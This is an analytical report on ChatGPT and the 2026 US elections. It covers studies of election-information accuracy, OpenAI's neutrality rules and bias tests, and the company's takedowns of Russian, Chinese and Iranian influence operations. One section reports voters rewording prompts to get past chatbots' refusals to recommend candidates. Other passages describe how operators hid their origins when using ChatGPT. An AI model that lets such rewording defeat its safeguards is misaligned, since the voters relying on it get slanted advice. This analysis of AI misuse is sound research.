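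*Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) found that about half of all the answers were inaccurate by this measure. OpenAI's GPT-4 did much better than the others, with 20% of its answers inaccurate, or about five out of 26. Anthropic's Claude was wrong nearly half the time, and the models from Google, Meta and Mistral were wrong more than 60% of the time. But GPT-4 left out important information about as often as the other models did.

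GPT-4 did best when it didn't try to answer in full. The teams asked GPT-4 and Google's Gemini where to vote in seven zip codes. GPT-4 declined to list polling places and gave correct links to official resources, while Gemini often gave long lists of addresses that were not polling places in the area. This supports OpenAI's decision to rely on links in 2024.

GPT-4's detailed answers contained mistakes that could have kept people from voting. It gave a would-be voter in Nevada a registration deadline weeks before the election, although the state has allowed Election Day registration since 2019. It also wrongly indicated that people with a felony conviction must have their rights restored before voting there. Nevada restores those rights automatically on release from prison. When asked about wearing a MAGA hat to vote in Texas, its answer was that state law allowed political clothing at the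 polls, but the law forbids clothing related to a candidate on the ballot.

None of GPT-4's answers mentioned CanIVote.org, and Angwin and colleagues questioned whether OpenAI was keeping its promise. But OpenAI had promised the link in ChatGPT, and the teams used OpenAI's API, the interface for developers, so the test doesn't show whether the link worked. Anthropic told the teams that its own pop-up, which sends people to TurboVote, would not appear through its API.

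A Meta spokesperson went further and called the analysis "meaningless" because it used APIs. That is too dismissive, because many companies build their own apps on these models, and a voter who uses one may get an answer without any of ChatGPT's safeguards. The 2026 feature could have the same weakness, since an outside developer's app won't necessarily include Democracy Works data.

### Fewer errors, but few links to state websites

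In October 2025, States United, a nonpartisan group that works with state officials on elections, asked ChatGPT how to register to vote in six competitive states and when their primary and general elections would take place. Its researchers collected 281 answers and checked every verifiable claim against official state websites. About 23 of the answers (8.2%) contained at least one error.

The tests in January and February 2026 used the free version of ChatGPT without a login. This time they covered only Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania but added questions about polling places, mail ballots, vote counting and candidates. They found no factual errors.

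This is real progress, but the drop from 8.2% to zero is less precise than it looks, because the two rounds covered different states and questions. The second round was also fairly small, with published percentages that fit a sample of about 160 ChatGPT answers. A sample of that size could contain no errors even if ChatGPT's true error rate on these questions were nearly 2%.

States United considered links to official sites more important than the error rate, and ChatGPT did poorly on this measure. Only 39.4% of its answers mentioned a state election website. The rate was 88.2% for questions about the closest polling place, but only 33.6% for other questions.

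States United explains that a chatbot couldn't match a voter's address to a precinct map in real time, so it had to refer people elsewhere for polling places. For questions about registration or mail voting, it could write a plausible answer from what it found on the web, and it often gave only that answer. A voter might learn the correct steps for registering without getting a link to the registration page.

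ChatGPT was weakest on candidates. It left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, compared with 35.7% for attorney general and 28.6% for secretary of state. The figure for governors seems to be based on only about 18 answers. Some of the lists were hard to get right, since at least nine people were running in Arizona and more could still enter. But ChatGPT made the task harder by relying on Wikipedia, which it linked to more than five times per answer about governors, rather than on state filing records.

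States United counted an answer as accurate but incomplete when it made no false claims and left out two candidates. This sensibly separates two problems, though the distinction doesn't much help the missing candidates or the voters who might have supported them.

The researchers recommended that AI companies always link to the relevant state site and show a standing referral outside the chatbot's text, so that it appears even when the answer is wrong. OpenAI has since done something close to both. The recommendations are sound, though States United is not a detached judge of Democracy Works, OpenAI's supplier. The two groups jointly published *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026) on 30 September, before OpenAI announced that the feature was live.

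### Harder questions, in English and Spanish

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies online disinformation and extremism, ran a tougher test in mid-June 2026. It chose ten states, partly because they had recently changed their election rules or were facing lawsuits over them. After consulting current and former election officials, the researchers wrote 15 questions a voter might ask in each state. Seven were the same for every state, and eight dealt with the state's own rules. They asked six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, all 150 questions in both English and Spanish.

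The researchers prepared a full answer to each question in advance. To get top marks, a model's answer had to be current, accurate and complete. An answer failed if an omission could lead to a missed deadline or a rejected ballot, even if everything in the answer was true.

GPT-5.5 performed best of the six models tested in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). In English, 89.3% of its answers met the standard and 16 were inadequate. In Spanish, 82% met the standard and 27 were inadequate. Across all six models, 71% of English answers and 55% of Spanish answers met the standard, so GPT-5.5 was also more consistent between languages.

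The most common problem in Spanish was omission. The basic answer was often right but left out an exception or deadline the voter needed to act on it. Literal translation caused other mistakes, such as confusing a polling place with a county election office. Democracy Works data may help with missing deadlines, but ChatGPT still has to translate American election terms correctly.

GPT-5.5 scored 70% in Arizona, its worst state. One question there was about how long voters have to confirm that a signature on a mail ballot is theirs when the election office can't match it. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days after the election, but the 2026 rule was five calendar days. With election day on 3 November, a voter who trusted the old rule would have expected a deadline of Tuesday 10 November, when the real one was Sunday 8 November.

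A current database should prevent mistakes like this one, as long as ChatGPT consults it. De la Fuente and colleagues found that models tended to handle a rule correctly when asked about it directly, but often missed it when asked a broader question. Utah asks mail voters to write a four-digit identification number on the ballot envelope, but in 2026 it could still verify a ballot by signature if the number was missing. When the researchers asked about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Only 4 of 36 answers to three broader questions about mail voting explained it.

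About 95% of GPT-5.5's citations on these questions were to government sites, compared with 38% for Gemini. But Gemini was the second most accurate model, so citing official pages didn't by itself make a model more accurate. An official page can be out of date, or a model can misread it.

ISD asked each question only once. A second run might have given slightly different results, so a gap of a few points between two models or two states doesn't mean much. The larger patterns, such as the drop from English to Spanish in every model, are more trustworthy.

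### Voter guides and battleground races in October 2026

Two larger studies came out in the two weeks before the midterms. In the first, Schaul and Duncan asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides. The task is difficult because the chatbot has to work out which districts an address is in, find every race and list the right candidates, and a mistake about the districts can make the races and candidates wrong too.

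The guides failed to name a congressional district 48% of the time, and when they named one, it was wrong 22% of the time. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they usually named no district. ChatGPT also invented a US Senate race in Missouri.

In *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, Wilkins (2026) presents the 48% figure under a subheading as an error rate, but it is the share of guides, from all six chatbots, that named no district. Leaving out the district is a serious flaw in a voter guide, but it is safer than sending someone to study the wrong candidates. About 11% of all the guides named the wrong district (22% of the 52% that named one). ChatGPT's rate was lower than that of the worst chatbots, which were wrong for more than one address in five.

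OpenAI responded that it fixes problems when it learns of them and pointed to its partnership with Democracy Works. After the *Post* contacted the company, ChatGPT appeared to change how it handled requests for voter guides, so the published results may not match what it did on election day.

The second study came from Innovating for the Public Good, which describes its work as research and development for democracy. It commissioned the digital arm of Dewey Square Group, a political consulting firm, to collect answers to common voter questions in 63 important House, Senate and governor's races. The researchers analysed 151,872 answers and more than 1.5 million citations from seven AI products, including ChatGPT. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports wrong and outdated answers about both voting and candidates.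 Accuracy varied substantially between products, and there were significant gaps between English and Spanish answers.

With so many answers, chance explains very little of the result, which is an advantage over ISD's single run. Using different questions, the study also supports ISD's findings that the choice of product matters and that Spanish speakers get a different standard of help. But a large sample doesn't make the results representative of all voters. The researchers chose hard-fought races, where candidates, court cases and news change quickly, while many Americans live in places with less eventful elections.

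It isn't clear how many voters such mistakes reached. Wilkins cites an October Pew survey in which 8% of US voters had used a chatbot to look up election information. Schaul and Duncan cite a National Conference on Citizenship survey in which two in five Americans had used AI for that purpose. The wording may explain much of the gap, because "AI" can include the summaries at the top of Google's search results, which people read without opening a chatbot. The Pew figure is probably the better estimate for ChatGPT.

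### Why the results differ

The researchers counted different things, so the rates for OpenAI's models aren't directly comparable, even though they seem to fall to zero by February 2026 and then rise again by June.

| When | What they tested | Questions | What counted against an answer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | GPT-4, through the API | 26 varied questions | Most raters found it inaccurate | 20% |
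| October 2025 | ChatGPT | Three basic questions, six states | A false claim | 8.2% |
| January and February 2026 | ChatGPT, free version | Wider set of questions, three states | A false claim | 0% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5, through the API with web search | 150 questions in English, ten states | False, outdated or incomplete | 10.7% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5, through the API with web search | The same questions in Spanish | False, outdated or incomplete | 18% |

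Suppose ChatGPT correctly tells a voter that they can vote by mail but doesn't say when the ballot has to arrive. States United would have found no factual error in that answer. ISD would probably have counted it as a failure, because the voter could miss the deadline. The same version of ChatGPT could therefore get a perfect score on States United's test and fail one question in ten on ISD's.

Error rates also depend on how difficult the questions are. The date of a general election is on thousands of websites, while Arizona's temporary rule on signatures is much harder to find. ISD deliberately looked for states with rules like that, so its 10.7% error rate is probably higher than what an average American would see. The Brennan Center's higher error rate isn't comparable with any of these because it covered six chatbots and included faulty citations.

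The best evidence of improvement is that a fifth of GPT-4's answers were inaccurate in 2024, while GPT-5.5 failed about a tenth of the English questions in 2026, even though ISD chose difficult states and also penalised omissions. The gain probably comes from both web search and newer models, but the tests can't separate their effects.

None of the rates in the table measures the Democracy Works feature. The first three tests took place before OpenAI announced the partnership in May 2026. ISD ran its test in June, before the feature's fall launch, and used the API rather than ChatGPT. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not fully reflect improvements from the partnership.

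It is unclear how much the October studies tested the feature. Schaul and Duncan wrote that the partnerships with Democracy Works had not prevented significant errors, but many of the 3,000 guides in the *Post*'s study may well date from before the launch. The *Post* published its results on 24 October, only four days after OpenAI reported that the feature was live, and collecting that many guides takes time. Most of the answers in the Dewey Square study, which came out on 26 October, probably also date from before the launch.

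The *Post* also tested whether ChatGPT could list the candidates on a voter's ballot, which OpenAI had not clearly promised. OpenAI said the feature covered registration, deadlines, voting locations and other election requirements. Democracy Works has ballot information in its data, but OpenAI did not say that ChatGPT would use it to list candidates. If ChatGPT takes the candidates from the web instead, it could give the right polling place and still get the ballot wrong.

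To judge the feature fairly, researchers would have to ask ChatGPT itself the same questions several times each, before and after the launch, and record whether the Democracy Works data appeared. Some questions should be in Spanish, some about a town with fewer than 5,000 people, and some about a rule that had changed that year. Some should also be indirect, the way people ask when they don't know a rule exists.

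## Keeping ChatGPT's political answers neutral

In January 2024, OpenAI said little about how ChatGPT should respond when voters ask whom to vote for. By 2026, it had made political neutrality one of the five aims of its election plan.

### From a passing mention to a separate aim

In its January 2024 post, OpenAI addressed neutrality only indirectly, saying it had spent years on tools to improve accuracy, "reduce bias" and decline certain requests. In its May slides, it listed objectivity as a principle it considered when designing its models. OpenAI did not disclose until 8 November, three days after the US election, that it had worked to stop ChatGPT from expressing political preferences or recommending candidates, even when users asked outright. It published no figures on how well this safeguard worked.

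In the 2026 plan, OpenAI promises to keep ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control". It says ChatGPT should not manipulate people, or hide relevant facts and viewpoints to nudge them in one direction. OpenAI did not repeat its 2024 statement about recommending candidates. The new commitment covers far more topics, but it is vaguer about how ChatGPT should respond when people ask whom to vote for, the question they are most likely to ask when filling out a ballot.

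Political pressure on AI companies had grown in the meantime. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying AI models that fail a test of "ideological neutrality", according to The New Republic. That month, Missouri's attorney general sent demand letters to OpenAI and three other companies because their chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism. Less than three months later, OpenAI published its own test of political bias. The company gave users' trust as the reason, though political pressure may also have influenced the decision.

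### What "objective by default" means

The commitment rests on a chapter called "Seek the truth together" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In the edition of 27 October 2025, the main rules for political conversations are:

- The model must never steer users towards an agenda of its own, whether by manipulation, selective emphasis or refusing to engage.
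- On factual questions it should follow the evidence. On moral questions it should generally explain the main views without taking a side, except on fundamental matters such as whether slavery is wrong.
- It should give the best arguments for each significant view, with more space for views that have more acceptance and better evidence.
- It should argue for one side if the user asks for that.
- It should not avoid a topic merely because the topic is controversial.

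OpenAI illustrates the default with a question about raising taxes on the wealthy. A good answer covers public revenue and fairness, then the risk that investment falls and rich people move their money abroad. But OpenAI also says the user should stay in control, which means that ChatGPT should make the case for taxes if a user writes that taxes are bad and challenges it to change their mind.

Objectivity in this sense doesn't require ChatGPT to give every view equal space, so it need not spend half an answer on a baseless claim of election fraud. But someone has to judge which views are significant and how good their evidence is, and people who disagree about politics often disagree about those judgments too.

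Developers can also turn off the neutral default. For example, OpenAI lets them build an app that always argues against affirmative action, and users may never learn of the instruction. OpenAI wants to keep such hidden slants out of ChatGPT itself, so the neutrality promise is weaker in apps built on its models.

None of OpenAI's examples of objectivity involves choosing a candidate. Its rules conflict on this, because naming someone looks like taking a side and declining to discuss the choice looks like avoiding a sensitive topic. OpenAI also concedes that its released models don't yet fully follow the document containing these rules.

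### OpenAI's test of its own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published on 9 October 2025, describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, drawn from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. OpenAI wrote five questions for each topic: one neutral, two mildly slanted and two emotionally charged, with each pair split between liberal and conservative. In the charged liberal prompt on immigration, the user asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and in the charged conservative one, the user calls immigration an invasion and asks why the military isn't used.

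GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, then graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased). It looked for five forms of bias:

- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting their words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** echoing the user's political stance and making it stronger.
- **Personal political expression:** presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
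- **Asymmetric coverage:** giving one side more weight when the user didn't ask for that.
- **Political refusals:** declining a political question without a valid reason.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, where zero is best. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate good behaviour scored above zero. The models stayed close to neutral on calm questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones, mostly by voicing opinions, covering one side or escalating. Charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

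That last result is hard to interpret because nobody can be sure that two prompts written from opposite sides are equally provocative. The models may agree more readily with liberal users, or OpenAI may have written angrier liberal questions.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes, homework and computer code. If 1% of responses were about politics, the estimate would mean up to 1% of those were biased. At the 2025 rate of 2.5 billion prompts a day, 0.01% is 250,000 responses a day.

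The test works well for comparing successive OpenAI models because the questions and grading stay the same. It is much weaker evidence that ChatGPT is neutral in a sense that both Republicans and Democrats would accept. OpenAI chose the topics, wrote the sample answers and decided what counted as bias, and its own model did the grading. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objected that the company never defines bias. That is a little harsh, since the five forms of bias are a working definition, but they mostly describe how a model talks. Only asymmetric coverage directly concerns which arguments the model includes, and grading it requires deciding which viewpoints are legitimate.

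Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, has found a weakness in GPT-5 as a grader. Anthropic tests for bias by sending a model paired requests from opposing sides and comparing the two answers. When it used GPT-5 to check its grading on 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite but didn't do what the user had asked, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. OpenAI gave its grader different instructions, so the same mistake may not affect its scores. If it does, OpenAI's test would undercount evasive answers.

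For elections, the most important omission is web search, which ChatGPT now uses for much of what it tells voters about candidates and current events. OpenAI excluded search because it depends on separate systems for finding and choosing sources. The detailed test was also only in US English and covered older models than the ones voters used in 2026. OpenAI cited the test in its 2026 plan without giving newer scores.

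### What outside tests found

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* graded sources as well as neutrality and accuracy. The company gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, health and other news topics. Experts from both parties defined what counted as a good answer, and Forum AI adjusted a set of AI judges until they agreed with the experts 86% of the time. The judges then graded 12,542 responses.

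Forum AI reported on 20 May 2026 that 90% of the answers about elections failed on at least one of accuracy, bias or choice of sources, which is less bad than it sounds. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Across all topics, almost a quarter of answers failed on neutrality and about 15% cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. These three shares total only about 76%, even if no answer failed in more than one way. The election answers must therefore have done worse than average on bias or sources, or Forum AI must have counted milder sourcing faults as failures.

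ChatGPT was the most accurate of the four, with errors in about 9% of its responses on all topics, compared with 25% for Gemini and over 40% for Claude and Grok. But when its election answers leaned to one side, they leaned left 92% of the time. Forum AI's announcement doesn't give the share of ChatGPT's answers that leaned at all, so the figure doesn't show how common the bias was. The AI judges disagreed with the experts in roughly one case in seven. Random mistakes wouldn't produce such a lopsided result, but a shared slant among the judges could.

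Forum AI also told each chatbot that voter ID laws protect democracy and, separately, that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with both statements. This is a different problem from left-wing bias, and it may matter more in practice, because a voter who asks a loaded question gets their own opinion back with supporting arguments.

ChatGPT also cited state-controlled media in 51% of its answers on foreign policy, the highest rate of the four. In one case, it used Russia's RT to explain why the American left criticises Trump. OpenAI's own test could not have detected this use of state-controlled media.

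Forum AI is independent of OpenAI, but it has a commercial interest in the results. Its co-founders are Campbell Brown, a former news anchor who later led news partnerships at Meta, and Robbie Goldfarb, who worked on AI trust and safety there. The company charges AI companies a monthly fee to evaluate their models and also supplies training data, according to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025). Its investors include the venture fund of Perplexity, which competes with all four chatbots in the study but was not included in it. Brown told Bloomberg that AI companies are "essentially grading their own homework". She has a point, but high failure rates also help Forum AI promote its services. OpenAI did not comment.

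OpenAI fared even worse in a June 2026 Washington Post test that put political questions to six models (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). GPT-5.5 gave one-sided, left-leaning answers 80% of the time, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*. The test's short answers left little room for a second viewpoint, but that can't fully explain the result, because Gemini presented both sides in 93% of cases under the same conditions, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

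Grok leaned right in Forum AI's study and left in the *Post*'s, while OpenAI's model leaned left in both. In a Stanford study a year earlier, described by Harrison (2025), Republicans and Democrats alike perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that Adam Berinsky and colleagues at MIT, who are studying what chatbots tell voters, said it was too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias. Berinsky still advised voters not to treat AI as a neutral source.

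### Filling in a ballot with a chatbot

ChatGPT still seems to follow OpenAI's 2024 policy when someone simply asks whom to vote for. In Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, none of six AI products named a candidate, and ChatGPT offered a neutral comparison instead.

Voters soon learned to reword their questions to get more useful answers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *'Who should I vote for?'*, a reprinted New York Times article, describes several people who used chatbots in the 2026 primaries. Chris Johnson, a registered Republican in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT which candidates were the most libertarian. It resisted at first, but when he told it to go by their voting history, it suggested Brad Raffensperger, who was running for governor. Johnson felt "a bit lazy" afterwards and wasn't sure everything was correct.

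Anthropic's Claude similarly declined to tell a Democrat in Los Angeles how to vote, then recommended the incumbent mayor after she asked for progressive voter guides and a strategy for keeping a Republican out of the run-off. A Baltimore voter who had spent about 20 hours researching his previous ballot finished this one in an hour with Claude, after checking some of its links.

These are anecdotes from people willing to talk to a reporter, but they are consistent with Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found most of their safeguards against taking sides easy to get around. The refusal therefore mainly affects people who give up after one attempt.

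### Whether ChatGPT should help people choose

Researchers at the University of Copenhagen think voters should not use chatbots for voting advice at all. The most popular ones all tended to favour certain parties, according to the university's *Researchers* (2026). The newsletter Free Systems, in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, gives an example from Japan, where ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would probably all recommend the Communist Party to a left-leaning voter. A chatbot's blind spot could mislead far more people than a friend's, because the chatbot could give millions of people the same advice. In the Japanese case, asking a second chatbot wouldn't help.

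Yamil Velez, a Columbia University political scientist, is more reluctant to dismiss the practice. He told the Times that "it is important to think about what is the alternative", since few voters will spend hours studying records at the county clerk's office. A year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary internet search, but he thinks the tools are becoming more accurate. David Rand, who studies AI persuasion at Cornell University, used AI for a school board election. He uploaded an hour-long video of a candidates' forum and asked who best matched his values. Friends who followed local politics more closely agreed with his picks.

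Rand gave the AI a source containing the candidates' own statements, an advantage most voters lack. Someone who only photographs a ballot gets answers based on whatever the chatbot finds online. Velez expects that to favour candidates who are prominent in local news and on social media. Campaign strategists are already publishing more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points. Velez would prefer tools that draw on a curated, verified database of candidates' positions.

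Much of the dispute is about what "help" means. Telling a voter that one candidate supports rent control and another opposes it is information, and under OpenAI's rules ChatGPT should give it. Recommending one candidate based on a dozen such positions requires choosing which issues count most, and ChatGPT can make those choices without showing them. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten suggested a sensible middle course, in which the voter has the AI build a table rating the candidates on criteria the voter sets, corrects it until it looks right, and then makes the final choice.

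OpenAI could offer that comparison openly, which would be more honest than a refusal that disappears when the user rewords the question. It would also let outsiders test the result. But a comparison is only fair if it includes everyone on the ballot, and ChatGPT's lists of candidates have often been incomplete. Until OpenAI connects it to reliable lists, ChatGPT is right not to pick a candidate, and it should warn voters that its comparison may leave someone out.

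## Finding and removing covert influence operations

Covert influence operations are organised attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Neutral answers protect people who ask ChatGPT questions, but they don't stop someone from requesting 200 short comments and posting them under invented names. Influence operations depend on requests like that, and many of the requests look ordinary. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, placed a meaningful share of the activity in a "gray zone", where a request to translate a text or create a website could come from a propagandist or a small business. ChatGPT can't refuse all such requests, so OpenAI has staff who look for patterns across accounts.

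In January 2024, OpenAI said it worked to "anticipate and prevent" abuse such as scaled influence operations. In 2026, it more modestly describes mainly detecting misuse and acting against it. This description is fairer, because in the cases below the operators had already published material before OpenAI announced a ban. The 2026 plan also prohibits deceiving people about the origin of AI-generated content, so publishing an AI-generated article under a fake author's name breaks the rules even if everything in the article is true.

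### How an investigation works

OpenAI published its first report devoted to influence operations in May 2024. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* noted that the company had not yet answered a question about exactly how it disrupted the operations. Later case reports explain much of this.

Some cases start with public material, such as the posts that led OpenAI to the Russian network it exposed in August 2026. Microsoft had already reported some of the websites run by STORM-2035, an Iranian operation from 2024, so investigators could compare them with activity on ChatGPT.

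Naushad UzZaman, co-founder of the security company Blackbird.AI, told Dark Reading that there is no reliable way to detect AI-written text. That is a serious problem for a newspaper or social network, which sees only the finished text. OpenAI is better placed because it can check whether its own models produced a particular post. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), for example, OpenAI reported that one group of suspicious accounts on X did not appear to have posted any text from its models.

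Investigators then look at how the ChatGPT accounts behave. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia or China, so operators there used VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from. They wrote their prompts in Russian or Simplified Chinese but often asked for comments in English. The Russian operators in the August 2026 case also told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues to their nationality, which must have made the accounts look more suspicious to reviewers.

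Operators have revealed a lot about their campaigns by using ChatGPT for office work. The Chinese operators had it edit work reports on how to keep fake Facebook accounts active, including advice on backup accounts. A Russian group used it for reports that discussed wages, hiring and firing. From these, OpenAI concluded that the group probably controlled a supposed Latin American think tank rather than just working for it. Such updates to the operators' bosses also revealed information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.

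Investigators connect accounts outside ChatGPT by comparing what the accounts post and when. In the June 2026 case, two sets of X accounts quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI judged that they probably belonged to one network. It was more cautious about a possible link to an earlier Chinese operation, because the only evidence was that both had shared the same images of the Philippine president.

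These methods work best against careless operators. A group that used ChatGPT only to polish its English, and kept its payroll and planning elsewhere, would leave OpenAI with far less to find.

### What OpenAI shares and what a ban achieves

Banning an operation's ChatGPT accounts doesn't remove its websites or social media profiles, so OpenAI has to share its findings with the companies that can remove them. After OpenAI shared information about STORM-2035, Meta confirmed that an Instagram account was connected to an Iranian network it had disrupted in December 2022, according to OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024). When OpenAI first announced the STORM-2035 bans in August 2024, it said it had also shared intelligence with government and political campaigns.

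Governments may now be less able to use warnings about influence operations. Jackson remarks in an interview with two Clemson University researchers that the US government may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor such operations (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*). In its 2026 plan, OpenAI promised to keep publishing reports but named no government body to receive its findings on influence operations.

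The STORM-2035 case also shows that the effect of a ban can be temporary. In *Iranian influence nexus* (2025), OpenAI reported banning five more accounts whose tweets and articles had appeared on outlets tied to STORM-2035 and a second Iranian operation, both of which it had acted against the year before. The new accounts had produced few items. The earlier bans may have reduced the activity, or the operators may have moved most of it to another model.

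Open-weight models are an easily available alternative, since anybody can download them and run them on their own computers, where no company can read the prompts or close the account. OpenAI learned from a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement that China's "cyber special operations" emphasise Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI could not explain why the operators in its June 2026 report had used ChatGPT anyway.

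Publishing a case may therefore damage an operation more than banning its accounts does. An operator can replace a ChatGPT account in minutes, but an editor who learns that a contributor doesn't exist can stop accepting their articles.

### Cases from 2024

The May 2024 report covered five operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and an Israeli company called STOIC, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel*. STOIC used AI to write and edit articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook and X, and to invent biographies for fake accounts. Some of its activity targeted elections in India.

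None of the five operations gained much of an audience. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped the operators write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, which was getting the material in front of people in a way that seemed credible.

STORM-2035 was aimed more directly at the US election. Its operators used ChatGPT to write articles of 700 to 900 words for five websites, some posing as progressive and others as conservative. They also wrote short comments in English and Spanish for more than a dozen fake people on X, who claimed to support one or the other presidential candidate. The operators added posts about beauty and fashion, perhaps to make the profiles look like those of ordinary users.

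Most of the posts drew little or no engagement, and OpenAI found no sign that people shared the articles widely. After Microsoft exposed the operation, one operator asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that the exposure proved Iranian operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones.

### Cases from 2026

The two Chinese operations in the June 2026 report targeted American debates about technology. One produced comments and images blaming data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other criticised US tariffs. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident, but the operators mostly wanted ordinary political opinions to post under false names. Hardly anyone responded to the posts.

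OpenAI has a stake in this subject because it needs data centres and benefits if people associate opposition to them with China. In the report, OpenAI does acknowledge that the operators exploited genuine public concerns, and it gives the campaigns the lowest possible impact rating. Still, the report is evidence about a few fake accounts and doesn't show why Americans object to data centres.

The network in the August report promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. Its website listed famous scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry.

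ChatGPT played a small part in the operation. The operators used it mainly for social media posts that sent readers to the site, while the articles came from other sources. The posts typically got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI could not establish how the Russian operators were connected to a few real people in Israel who appeared to have represented the institute at conferences.

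In October, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about a Russian operation it called "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines". Dark Clark ran the Social Research Center, the supposed Latin American think tank mentioned above, whose invented leader was Mia Clark. The center's local employees wrote most of its material themselves, apparently without knowing they were working for Russians.

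The group mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but it also interfered in local politics. During protests in Bolivia in May, it released a fake recording of a water company employee saying the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The Bolivian government denied the claim, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI called Dark Clark "the most complex attempt to run a front identity" it had disrupted, but did not attribute it to a particular Russian agency.

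The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. The count includes syndicated articles, so there may be fewer different texts. One of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", had an opinion column about the war with Iran in a small Florida newspaper. Articles under his name also ran in Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor (Mina, 2026, *Iran's Borrowed Faces*).

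ChatGPT was more central to this operation, because the operators used it to revise the English articles. Ahmed quotes Darren Linvill, one of the Clemson researchers, as saying the copy "looked and felt and read authentic". i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026) reports that the operators also produced social media comments portraying the United States as aggressive and Iran as a victim. Their output increased after the war began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). OpenAI thought the work resembled that of a firm running influence campaigns for hire.

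### Why the impact ratings rose

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo designed for the Brookings Institution before joining the company. The scale runs from one to six and measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Category One operations stay on a single platform, and real users don't pick them up. Category Three operations run on several platforms and show signs of having reached real audiences. The higher categories cover operations that spread beyond social media, for example into the mainstream press.

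| Operation | Origin | What the operators produced | Reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOIC, May 2024 | Israeli company | Articles, comments, fake biographies | Little engagement | Two at most |
| STORM-2035, August and October 2024 | Iran | Articles for five websites; comments on X and Instagram | Little or no engagement on most posts | Low end of two |
| Data centre and tariff campaigns, June 2026 | China | Comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | One |
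| International Burke Institute, August 2026 | Russia | Promotional posts and replies | Few views; larger Telegram channels | Low end of three |
| Dark Clark, October 2026 | Russia | Think-tank material, fake audio | Fact-checks and official denials | Five |
| Bogus Bylines, October 2026 | Iran | Articles by fake journalists; comments | Almost 100 articles in real outlets; few reactions | Four |

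The October cases were the first that OpenAI rated as high-impact, as Johnson points out. They only partly support the conclusion that better AI made propaganda more effective. The two most successful operations both had an answer to Nimmo's distribution problem. The Iranians reached readers through existing publications, and the Russians employed local people who believed in their jobs. AI probably helped the Iranians more, since editors would have been quicker to reject clumsy English.

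The rating also applies to the whole operation, not just ChatGPT's part in it. Dark Clark used other AI tools besides ChatGPT, so its rating of five doesn't mean that OpenAI's models produced the recording the Bolivian government had to deny.

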